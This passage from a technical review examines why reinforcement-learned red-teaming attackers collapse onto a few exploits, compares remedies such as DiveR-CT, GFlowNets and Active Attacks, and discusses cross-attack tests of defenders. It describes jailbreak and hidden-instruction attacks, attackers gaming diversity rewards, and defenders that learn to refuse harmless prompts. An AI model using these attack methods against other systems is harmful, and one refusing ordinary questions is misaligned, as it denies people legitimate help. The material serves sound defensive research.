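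In theory, an entropy bonus should help with tied exploits. Adding it to the earlier derivation for the KL penalty gives

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\beta\,\ln\dfrac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} + R(A)-R(B)}{\beta+\lambda_E}$$

If A and B earn the same reward and $\lambda_E$ equals $\beta$, starting odds of 2 to 1 shrink to about 1.4 to 1. But A and B are individual texts, not strategies, so an attacker can earn the bonus by rewording one trick. This is consistent with the result in AdvGRPO, where neither token-entropy method restored variety of strategy.

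More careful updates don't seem to be enough either. Tava capped the number of attacks used in each update, raised the learning rate gradually and clipped changes in token probabilities, and all three attackers still narrowed. Tava included no run without these precautions, so they may still have slowed the narrowing.

Removing the KL penalty to keep an attacker varied can make training less effective. In *RedRFT*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) rebuilt five red-teaming methods on the same PPO code and found the penalty essential for effective training.

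### Giving the attacker varied goals

A policy that always gives the same output for the same input can still produce varied attacks if its inputs vary. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used this in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. They tested their attackers at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most likely next token, so nearly all the variety had to come from the input.

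Their method has two stages. In the first, a language model writes many attack goals or extracts them from a dataset of human attempts. Each goal comes with a yes-or-no question that a grader uses to check the target's reply. In the second, the attacker receives a goal and a simple example attack, and is rewarded for succeeding and for staying close to the example. The examples seldom work, but they are varied, and the reward for staying close to them is meant to preserve that variety.

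Varied goals didn't produce varied strategies. The attacker would, for instance, request a satirical opinion piece for one harmful goal after another. Beutel and colleagues therefore had it write several attacks in a row for each goal, five in training and ten in testing, while it could see its earlier attempts and their results. From the second attack on, it also earned

$$R_{\text{Div}} = 1 - \max_{t<T}\; \mathrm{sim}\big(\phi_{\text{style}}(p_t),\, \phi_{\text{style}}(p_T)\big)$$

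where $p_T$ is the new attack, $p_t$ an earlier one and $\phi_{\text{style}}$ the embedding with the directions that encode the goal removed. Only the most similar earlier attack counts. They multiplied the different rewards together, so that an attacker couldn't make up for failure with novelty.

The table shows results against GPT-4 Turbo, averaged over three runs. Higher diversity figures mean more varied attacks.

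| Attacker | Success | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reward for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity-driven | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Varied goals | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Varied goals, several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Varied goals, several attempts, rewarded for new style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

All the remedies kept the attacker more varied than plain reinforcement learning did, but none kept it nearly as varied as the untrained attacker. The curiosity-driven attacker was also unreliable, with a success rate that varied by 42 percentage points between runs.

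But the attackers largely ignored their goals. Half of the success reward came from the goal's question and half from a general content filter, and the filter was easier to satisfy. Judged by the goal's question, the attacker with varied goals succeeded 15% of the time, while those with several attempts succeeded only 3% of the time. Further tests suggested that staying close to the examples increased diversity more than the goal-specific grading did.

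In a second task, the attackers hid instructions in material that GPT-4 Turbo read while working for a user. Here the goal's question was the only measure of success. The success rate rose from 2% without reinforcement learning to 32–42% with it, while overall diversity fell only slightly, from 0.23 to about 0.20. Style diversity fell more, from 0.78 to 0.50–0.62. Varied goals preserved the variety of the attacks' requests better than the variety of their style.

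One could vary the attacker's tricks in the same way. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) used about 36,000 training prompts built from a list of example harmful goals and a list of methods for disguising a request. A language model wrote both lists, so no prompt directly instructs the attacker to try a disguise that is missing from the second list.

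### Success as a threshold

A red team may have little reason to prefer a reply that scores 0.96 for toxicity to one that scores 0.83. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, therefore trained attackers to be as novel as possible while keeping the average score above a threshold $d$. Leaving out a similar constraint against gibberish, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}\big[N(x) + \lambda\,(R(y)-d)\big]$$

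where $N(x)$ combines the novelty rewards, the entropy bonus and the KL penalty. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the average score is too low and falls once it is high enough.

At any given moment, the attacker is still trained on a weighted sum of novelty and success, as in curiosity-driven red teaming, but the weight now adjusts automatically. The threshold applies to average success, so many individual attacks can fail. With thresholds of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the success rates were 87%, 69% and 49%.

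To compare the methods fairly, Zhao and colleagues adjusted the curiosity method's weight on success until the method succeeded about as often as DiveR-CT. The attacker and target were both small GPT-2 models.

| Attacker | Success | Wording diversity (1 − Self-BLEU) | Mean embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 89% | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Curiosity, standard weight on success | 87% | 0.57 | 0.36 |
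| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.9 | 87% | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Curiosity, lower weight | 69% | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.7 | 69% | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Curiosity, lowest weight | 44% | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.5 | 49% | 0.84 | 0.40 |

Most of the improvement came with the novelty rewards, which DiveR-CT and the curiosity method both use. DiveR-CT added a clear gain in wording diversity at the highest success rate and smaller gains elsewhere. Lowering the curiosity method's weight on success raised its wording diversity from 0.57 to 0.80, so pressure to succeed seems to reduce variety. Zheng and colleagues also found that DiveR-CT outperformed the curiosity method when both ran on the same code.

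The threshold may also reduce the attacker's incentive to exploit the grader's errors. Zhao and colleagues rescored the attacks with a toxicity classifier not used in training. The plain attacker's success rate dropped sharply, while DiveR-CT's fell less than those of other methods with comparable success rates.

As with the curiosity method, the diversity figures cover the whole training run. The average score kept swinging above and below the threshold, and Zhao and colleagues think these swings helped the attacker drop one topic and take up another. If so, much of the variety may have come from the attacker changing topics during training.

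### Sampling in proportion to reward

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, train a policy to produce each attack with probability proportional to its reward. Lee, Kim and colleagues first applied them to red teaming in 2024.

Suppose there are only three possible attacks, with rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2. The rewards add up to $Z = 2.0$, so the attacker should use the attacks 50%, 40% and 10% of the time. An attacker that maximized average reward would use only the first.

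A common way to train a GFlowNet is to minimize the trajectory balance loss,

$$L(y) = \big(\ln Z + \ln \pi(y) - \ln R(y)\big)^2$$

where $y$ is now the attack and $R(y)$ its average reward. The loss is zero for every attack only if $\pi(y) = R(y)/Z$. But no one can add up the rewards of all possible prompts, so the system has to estimate $Z$ as it trains. *Stable-GFlowNet* blames this estimate for much of the instability in earlier GFlowNet attackers. It compares pairs of attacks instead, which cancels $Z$:

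$$L(y_1,y_2) = \left(\ln\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} - \ln\frac{R(y_1)}{R(y_2)}\right)^2$$

Suppose the attacker uses the three attacks 90%, 8% and 2% of the time. The second and third are already in the right ratio of 4 to 1, so the loss for that pair is zero. The first is 11.25 times as common as the second but earns only 1.25 times as much. The loss for the first and second is therefore $(\ln 9)^2$, or about 4.8, and training makes the first attack less common relative to the second. Ordinary reinforcement learning would make the first attack even more common.

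*Stable-GFlowNet* ignores pairs of prompts with almost equal rewards during training, since the difference may be noise. It also adds a fluency filter that heavily penalizes any prompt whose least likely tokens are too improbable, to stop the attacker from earning reward with gibberish.

The table shows results for 1,024 attacks on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, averaged over three runs. The researchers counted distinct attacks by grouping successful prompts with similar embeddings.

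| Attacker | Success | Distinct successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 92% | 3 |
| PPO with novelty rewards | 37% | 4 |
| GFlowNet with trajectory balance | 94% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 93% | 134 |

The ordinary GFlowNet's attacks had a Self-BLEU of 0.98, close to complete repetition, even though the optimum of its objective is a varied policy. Training therefore doesn't always reach the optimum. GFlowNets also learn largely from attacks that the attacker writes, so an attack it almost never writes gets little correction. Both GFlowNet attackers in the table reduced this problem by also training on a store of earlier successful attacks. The plain PPO attacker had no such store, so the objective isn't the only difference between it and the GFlowNet attackers.

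Much of Stable-GFlowNet's improvement came from the fluency filter. With no protection against gibberish, neither loss produced a successful attack. Multiplying the reward by the prompt's probability under a reference model gave 14 and 20 distinct attacks for the two losses, while using the filter instead gave 67 and 108. Ignoring near-ties raised the 108 to 121. Replacing the estimate of $Z$ with a batch average or median worked about as well as comparing pairs, giving 106 and 110 distinct attacks.

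The method isn't fully stable. When the researchers tried its attacks on Llama-3.2-3B, the success rate averaged 15%, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points across three runs. With the fluency threshold set to −20 or lower, the attacker found no attacks that worked. Its attacks also concentrated on violent crime, so the 134 groups of prompts may not represent 134 different weaknesses.

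The poor result for novelty rewards conflicts with the DiveR-CT experiments, where they did well. The settings may explain the conflict, since the novelty weight has to suit the target model. In the DiveR-CT tests, the curiosity method with its standard novelty weight succeeded far less often against stronger Llama models.

### Starting from a more varied attacker

*ToxiPrompt* (Lee and Lee, 2026) splits training into two stages. The first rewards the attacker only for novelty, and a separate model then paraphrases the best prompts. The second rewards the attacker for drawing toxic replies. During this stage, a KL penalty pulls the attacker toward the varied policy from the first stage, and the penalty gradually weakens. The finished attacker had a Self-BLEU of 0.03 (lower means more varied), compared with 0.43 for a GFlowNet and 0.47 for the curiosity method, and it drew more toxic replies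 than either.

We would expect this if the starting model largely determines which exploits survive. But the comparison doesn't show how much the varied start contributed, because the second stage also includes a novelty reward and an entropy bonus, and Lee and Lee chose the final version partly for its diversity.

### Keeping a winner in every cell

Rainbow Teaming (Samvelyan et al., 2024) applies quality-diversity search to prompts. It stores attacks in a grid with attack styles along one side and topics along the other. A language model rewrites stored attacks to suit other cells. A new attack replaces the old one in its cell only if it works better, so a highly successful story prompt can't displace a weaker attack of another style.

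*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a search guided by a single harmfulness score can keep selecting the same family of attacks. This fits what Shihab and Afrin found when their search kept only the highest-scoring edits.

People have to choose the styles and topics, so the grid doesn't protect a kind of attack that nobody thought of. The same trick can also spread across many topics. *Stable-GFlowNet* reports 33 distinct attacks for Rainbow Teaming, but its figures for the method's success conflict, with a rate of 66% in one place and only 38 successes in 1,024 attempts (about 4%) in another.

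### When the attacker games the diversity reward

A diversity reward is another grader, and attackers can exploit it too. Beutel and colleagues found that an attacker could increase its measured diversity just by adding arbitrary text to its attacks, so they introduced a length penalty.

Zhao and colleagues describe a flaw in the curiosity method's embedding reward, which compares each new attack with the average of all earlier ones. Suppose the attacker has written 10,000 prompts and then finds an odd one whose average similarity to them is zero. After 100 copies of the odd prompt, its average similarity is still only about 0.01, so the attacker can keep repeating it for nearly the full reward. In their experiments, the curiosity method's attacks drifted mostly in one direction in embedding space, which is consistent with this flaw.

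DiveR-CT measures a new attack's novelty against only its 16 nearest neighbors, so an unusual prompt would lose all its novelty after 16 copies. When Zhao and colleagues added this nearest-neighbor comparison to the curiosity method, the mean embedding distance rose from 0.36 to 0.39 at a similar success rate.

Measurements can miss such gaming. Beutel and colleagues report that the curiosity-driven attacks looked fairly uniform to a human reader, despite seemingly high diversity scores. Zheng and colleagues note that earlier studies had evaluated attackers with the novelty rewards recorded during training, and had not excluded gibberish. DiveR-CT uses the same embedding model for its reward and its evaluation, so an attacker that learned to exploit flaws in the model would also score as more varied in the evaluation.

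### Which causes do the remedies support?

The remedies support training dynamics more than any other explanation for the collapse. Attackers stayed more varied when training made an overused attack less rewarding, through novelty rewards, comparison with earlier attempts or a GFlowNet's loss. Novelty rewards also change which policy is best, so they can't separate the effect of the dynamics from that of the objective. The ordinary GFlowNet comes closer to separating them, because it collapsed even though its objective favored variety. Sinha and colleagues' experiment with rewards divided by frequency also supports training dynamics.

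Reducing the pressure to succeed also made attacks more varied, both in the KL tests and in the curiosity method. But DiveR-CT's advantage over a well-tuned curiosity method was modest, so maximizing success is probably not the main problem once an attacker is also rewarded for novelty.

Hong and colleagues' curiosity-driven attackers found more working attacks on the harder targets, which gives some support to the idea that too little exploration is a cause. The starting model seems to matter too. Tying Stable-GFlowNet's reward to a reference model greatly reduced the number of distinct attacks, although the filter used in its place may have helped in other ways.

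An attacker can avoid collapse even when its target is frozen. All the attackers in these experiments except Tava's faced frozen targets, and several stayed far more varied than attackers trained by plain reinforcement learning against the same target.

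## What does a defender trained on a collapsed attacker fail to learn?

Developers who train attackers usually want to use the attacks as training data, so that a defender can learn to refuse them. If the attacker collapses, the defender may learn to refuse one exploit and little else. Researchers look for such gaps with a cross-attack test, in which they train a separate defender on each attacker's output, then attack every defender with every attacker.

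### How to read a cross-attack table

Suppose a chatbot gives way to harmful requests when they are part of a story and when they are encoded. One attacker writes only stories, another writes only encoded requests, and a third writes each half the time. The figures below are invented and give the share of attacks that succeed:

| Defender trained on (invented data) | Story attacker | Encoding attacker | Mixed attacker |
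|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| Stories | 2% | 78% | 40% |
| Encoded requests | 88% | 4% | 46% |
| Both | 4% | 6% | 5% |

A developer who tested each defender only against its own attacker would see attacks succeed 2%, 4% and 5% of the time, and would choose the defender trained on stories because its rate is lowest. But 78% of encoded requests still work on that defender, compared with 80% on the untrained chatbot, so it has learned almost nothing about encodings. The defender trained on both kinds of attack is by far the safest, even though its own attacker succeeds most often, at 5%.

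The top row is needed because an attack that never worked would also score zero against a trained defender. Even a complete table can't show a weakness that none of the attackers exploits.

### An early test with one repeated prompt

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, ran this test on Gemma-2b-it, a small Google chatbot. They trained one copy of GPT-2 as an attacker using REINFORCE with a KL penalty, and it collapsed onto a single prompt. They trained another copy as a GFlowNet and stored the prompts it wrote during training that were both effective and fluent. They then trained a fresh attacker to imitate the stored prompts, giving each one equal weight. For comparison, they had GPT-2 write attacks from a few examples, without reinforcement learning. These attacks were varied but seldom worked.

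Each attacker wrote 1,024 prompts. Gemma wrote a refusal to each, and the researchers trained a copy of Gemma on the results. The table shows how often attacks then drew harmful replies, averaged over five runs:

| Defender trained on | REINFORCE attacker | GFlowNet attacker | Attacker trained on stored prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.5% | 11.6% | 85.2% |
| Attacks written from examples | 0% | 10.8% | 82.5% |
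| REINFORCE attacks | 0% | 11.1% | 81.1% |
| GFlowNet attacks | 0% | 11.1% | 88.1% |
| Attacks from the stored-prompt attacker | 0% | 0.7% | 3.8% |

The defender trained on REINFORCE's attacks blocked every attack from the attacker it trained against, but was nearly as vulnerable as the untrained model to the attacker in the last column. The defender trained on varied but weak attacks was just as vulnerable to that attacker. Only training on attacks that were both varied and effective produced a broadly resistant defender. That defender also let through only 1.7% of the attacks written from examples, while the other defenders in the table let through 15% to 19%.

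The REINFORCE prompt also stopped working on defenders that had never trained on it, so this exploit was easy to remove. It was specific to a few models. In tests on ten other chatbots, it succeeded 91% of the time on one and never on the other nine. The stored-prompt attacker's attacks worked on all ten, with success rates between 23% and 77%.

### Active Attacks

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, built on this method by changing the target during training. Each round has three steps:

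1. A GFlowNet attacker trains for 1,000 steps. The prompts that draw harmful replies go into a permanent store.
2. The target writes refusals to the stored prompts and trains on them, so these prompts stop earning reward.
3. The researchers return the attacker to its starting weights and clear its recent examples. The next round begins against the strengthened target.

After five rounds, they trained a final attacker to imitate the whole store and used its prompts to train the defender. Updating the target between rounds added only about 6% to the training time. The attacker was Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the grader was Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta that sorts harmful content into 11 hazard categories.

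Yun and colleagues report that the earlier methods each converged on one category, while Active Attacks reached six. Their examples for one target, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, are:

| Attacker | What it asked about | Hazard categories |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Gaining access to a secure network, in almost the same words each time | Nonviolent crimes |
| Curiosity-driven | Network flaws that allow attacks | Nonviolent crimes |
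| GFlowNet | Finding out where someone lives | Privacy |
| Active Attacks | Hurting people, network access, tetanus treatment, home addresses, dislike of other races, fetishes | Violent crimes, nonviolent crimes, specialized advice, privacy, hate, sexual content |

Some of these attackers had looked varied by embedding distance, so the researchers also measured how often two prompts fell into different categories. By that measure, only Active Attacks combined variety with a high success rate.

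They then ran the cross-attack test on four targets with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using three seeds for each. Converted from the published defense rates to attack success, the averages are:

| Defender trained on | REINFORCE | Curiosity-driven | GFlowNet | Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92% | 82% | 97% | 89% |
| REINFORCE attacks | 0.02% | 17% | 37% | 55% |
| Curiosity-driven attacks | 13% | 0% | 39% | 49% |
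| GFlowNet attacks | 7% | 16% | 2% | 28% |
| Active Attacks | 0% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

All four kinds of defender blocked nearly all the prompts from the attacker they were trained against. Only the defender trained on Active Attacks also blocked nearly all the prompts from the other attackers. The defender trained on REINFORCE let through more than half of the prompts from Active Attacks.

The paper's headline figure, an improvement in cross-attack success "from 0.07% to 31.28%" (more than 400-fold), compares two different matchups on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The GFlowNet attacker succeeded 0.07% of the time against the defender trained on Active Attacks, and the Active Attacks attacker succeeded 31.28% of the time against the defender trained on GFlowNet attacks. The ratio means little because the smaller number is close to zero. If each seed's test used 1,024 prompts, 0.07% is about two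 successes in 3,072 attempts. The larger number had a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points across seeds. The average gap over all four targets, 28% against 0.2%, is better evidence.

The experiment supports the idea that an attacker finds more exploits when the ones it relies on stop earning reward. But as in the Go experiments, the target changed and a new training run began at the same time, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

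### Exploits that never reach the defender

The simplest gap comes from exploits that the attacker never samples. Active Attacks also misses some of these. When Yun and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B as the attacker, with the same target and grader, the printed examples included a sex-related crime, a category missing from the default attacker's examples. The hazard categories also describe an attack's topic, not its technique. Every attacker in the study could write at most 20 tokens, too few for an elaborate story or a long persona. The defender's 99.7% average defense rate therefore measures resistance to short, mostly plain questions. The defender might do much worse against long DAN jailbreaks, which AdvGRPO's defenders resisted poorly.

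An attacker can also sample a kind of attack without getting good at it. Padmakumar and colleagues report that their attacker succeeded 85% of the time on the kinds of goal it had trained on, up from 34% before training, but only 29% of the time on other goals, up from 21%. A defender facing this attacker would get much harder practice on the kinds of goal the attacker had trained on. In the researchers' initial experiments, attackers trained on a single goal wrote simpler attacks and exploited the grader more often.

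Other exploits appear early in training and then fade. In Tava's runs, requests for another format became much rarer, so a defender trained only on the finished attackers' output would have seen fewer of them. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that such gaps can leave a defender vulnerable. The defender trained on the finished GFlowNet attacker's output failed against 88% of the prompts from an attacker that imitated what the same GFlowNet run had found during training. But this figure exaggerates the effect of forgetting, because only about 12% of the finished attacker's prompts worked, so its defender had few effective attacks to learn from.

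Storing successful attacks addresses this problem and also helps the defender retain what it learned from earlier attacks. Yun and colleagues train their final defender on a mixture of attacks from all rounds, because a defender trained on one round after another could become biased toward the latest attacks.

### The boundary with harmless prompts

A defender must also learn which prompts to answer. An attacker rewarded only for eliciting harmful replies isn't trained to write harmless prompts that resemble its attacks. If it writes a thousand versions of one question about network access, the defender can learn to refuse every question about networks. Self-RedTeam and AdvGame avoid this by including harmless prompts in the game, but Lee et al. and Yun et al. trained their defenders only on refusals.

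Some of Yun and colleagues' example prompts should probably be answered, including a question about the treatment of choice for tetanus and requests for Senator Susan Collins's phone number and a strategy to keep other users off one's own network. The grader classified the replies as harmful, so similar prompts may have taught the defender to refuse ordinary questions. Evaluation sets can also mislabel acceptable prompts as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities and found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

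Yun and colleagues checked that training hadn't reduced the target's scores on six general benchmarks, but they didn't test whether it still answered harmless prompts that resemble attacks. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *AttentionSwitch* why the benchmarks aren't enough. They trained several chatbots on 15 harmful and 15 harmless examples, then measured how often they refused each kind of prompt. After they fine-tuned one of the chatbots, Vicuna, with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, it rejected every attack. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, barely changed, from 50.4 to 49.8, but the share of harmless prompts it answered fell from 97.8% to 80.6%.

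Ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-3.1 on the same 30 examples did far more damage. The model rejected 98.7% of attacks but answered only 4.4% of harmless prompts. It would look like an excellent defender if measured only by attack success rate, even though it was almost useless as a chatbot.

### How a falling success rate can mislead

The success rate is an average over the attacks that one attacker writes. If $p(x)$ is the probability that it writes attack $x$, and $s(x)$ is the probability that $x$ works on the defender, then

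$$\text{success rate} = \sum_x p(x)\,s(x)$$

An exploit that the attacker almost never uses adds almost nothing to this sum, however well it works. The earlier attacker uses exploit A 97.1% of the time and exploit B 1.9% of the time. If the defender learns to refuse only A, the attacker's success rate falls from 99% to 1.9%, but anyone who knows exploit B still succeeds every time.

The cross-attack results in *Stable-GFlowNet* contain a real version of this. Its PPO attacker nearly always beat the original target, but with only a few distinct attacks. The researchers trained defenders on the output of four other attackers, including Rainbow Teaming and Jailbreak-R1, an attacker trained with GRPO. All the defenders also trained on a shared set of harmful prompts. The table shows the success of three attackers against each:

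| Defender trained on | PPO attacker | Defender's own attacker | Stable-GFlowNet attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet | 0.03% | 4.7% | 22.5% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 0% | 0.3% | 56.3% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 0.03% | 1.8% | 83.2% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

All four defenders look almost perfect against the PPO attacker, but the Stable-GFlowNet attacker exposes large differences between them. The most striking case is the defender trained on Rainbow Teaming's attacks, which covered a grid of styles and topics. It resisted nearly all of those attacks, but their variety evidently didn't protect it from attacks outside the list of styles and topics that people had written in advance.

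Training the defender can also change the judge's errors. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail 50% of the time and a judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. The measured attack success rates still average 46% for one system and 60% for the other, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on their replies. The same problem can arise when comparing a defender before and after training, so a small drop in its measured attack success rate may come from the judge.

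Testing with other fixed attackers helps, but it can still miss an exploit that an attacker would find by training against the finished defender. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns that defenses can look "deceptively easy" to build when researchers test only against fixed attacks, and it describes adaptive attacks that fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defenses. The hardened Go programs also resisted old attackers and then lost to new ones. Kirchner and colleagues came closer to testing for such exploits when they trained new provers, some with different rewards, against finished verifiers. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Yun and colleagues report results for an attacker trained from scratch against the finished defender, so the low figures in the last rows of their tables may be too low.

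### When narrow training is enough

Training on one exploit can still protect against others. In Yun and colleagues' results, a defender trained on a REINFORCE attacker's nearly identical prompts cut the GFlowNet attacker's success from 97% to 37% and that of Active Attacks from 89% to 55%. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the defender trained on REINFORCE prompts barely improved against the strongest attacker. The two studies used different targets and training settings, and either difference could explain the contrast. Excessive refusal could also explain it, but neither study measured that.

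How well training on narrow attack data generalizes also seems to depend on the model being trained. Yun and colleagues trained nine other models on the prompts found against Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. After training on GFlowNet's prompts, Llama-3.1-8B blocked 99.7% of a mixed set of attacks, slightly more than after training on the prompts from Active Attacks. Llama-3.2-3B blocked only 56% after training on GFlowNet's prompts, compared with 99% after training on those from Active Attacks.

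Obidov and colleagues provide the best evidence that a few examples can be enough, because they also tested harmless prompts. Their method leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged and adjusts the strength of about a fifth of its attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. After training on the same 30 examples, Llama-3.1 rejected 99.6% of attacks, up from 87.5%, and OpenChat-3.5 rejected 91.6%, up from 43.2%. The test covered nine kinds of attack, six of which were absent from training. Both models still answered about 98% of ordinary harmless prompts, although Llama-3.1's refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful rose from 7.6% to 13.2%. But the small training set did not come from a collapsed attacker. Its 15 harmful examples included plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and machine-optimized strings.

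Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* that new jailbreaks mostly recombine old skills, which is a reason to expect a defender to generalize somewhat. They extracted 16,901 skills from 32 papers and reduced them to about 397 basic ones. They report that a few of the skills found in attacks from before August 15, 2024 were enough to reconstruct later attacks. For instance, two separately developed methods disguise requests as academic work. A defender that has learned to see through this disguise may therefore resist future attacks that use it. But if the attacker has collapsed onto one skill, the defender gets practice against few of the others.

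Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, go further and report that a single safety example can fully restore a chatbot's alignment after harmful fine-tuning. The model had already learned to refuse before the harmful fine-tuning, and the example brought that behavior back, so the result is weaker evidence that one example could teach a model to resist an attack it had never resisted.

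Even if training on a collapsed attacker fixes only one exploit, that exploit may be the most important one. If an automated attacker finds it first, other attackers may find it quickly too, and once it is public, people can copy it, as the Go expert did with the ring attack. The benefit depends on how closely the automated attacker's exploits match the ones people will use. Two results suggest that the match can be poor. The REINFORCE prompt worked on only one of ten other chatbots, and AdvGRPO produced fictional framings, while real users share DAN personas. None of these studies weights exploits by how often people use them or how much harm they cause.

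Active Attacks also gets its attacker to find other exploits by fixing the dominant one. Yun and colleagues found that the variety of attacks grew for about five rounds and then leveled off, so a developer who stops after the first repair would miss many of the attacks found in later rounds.
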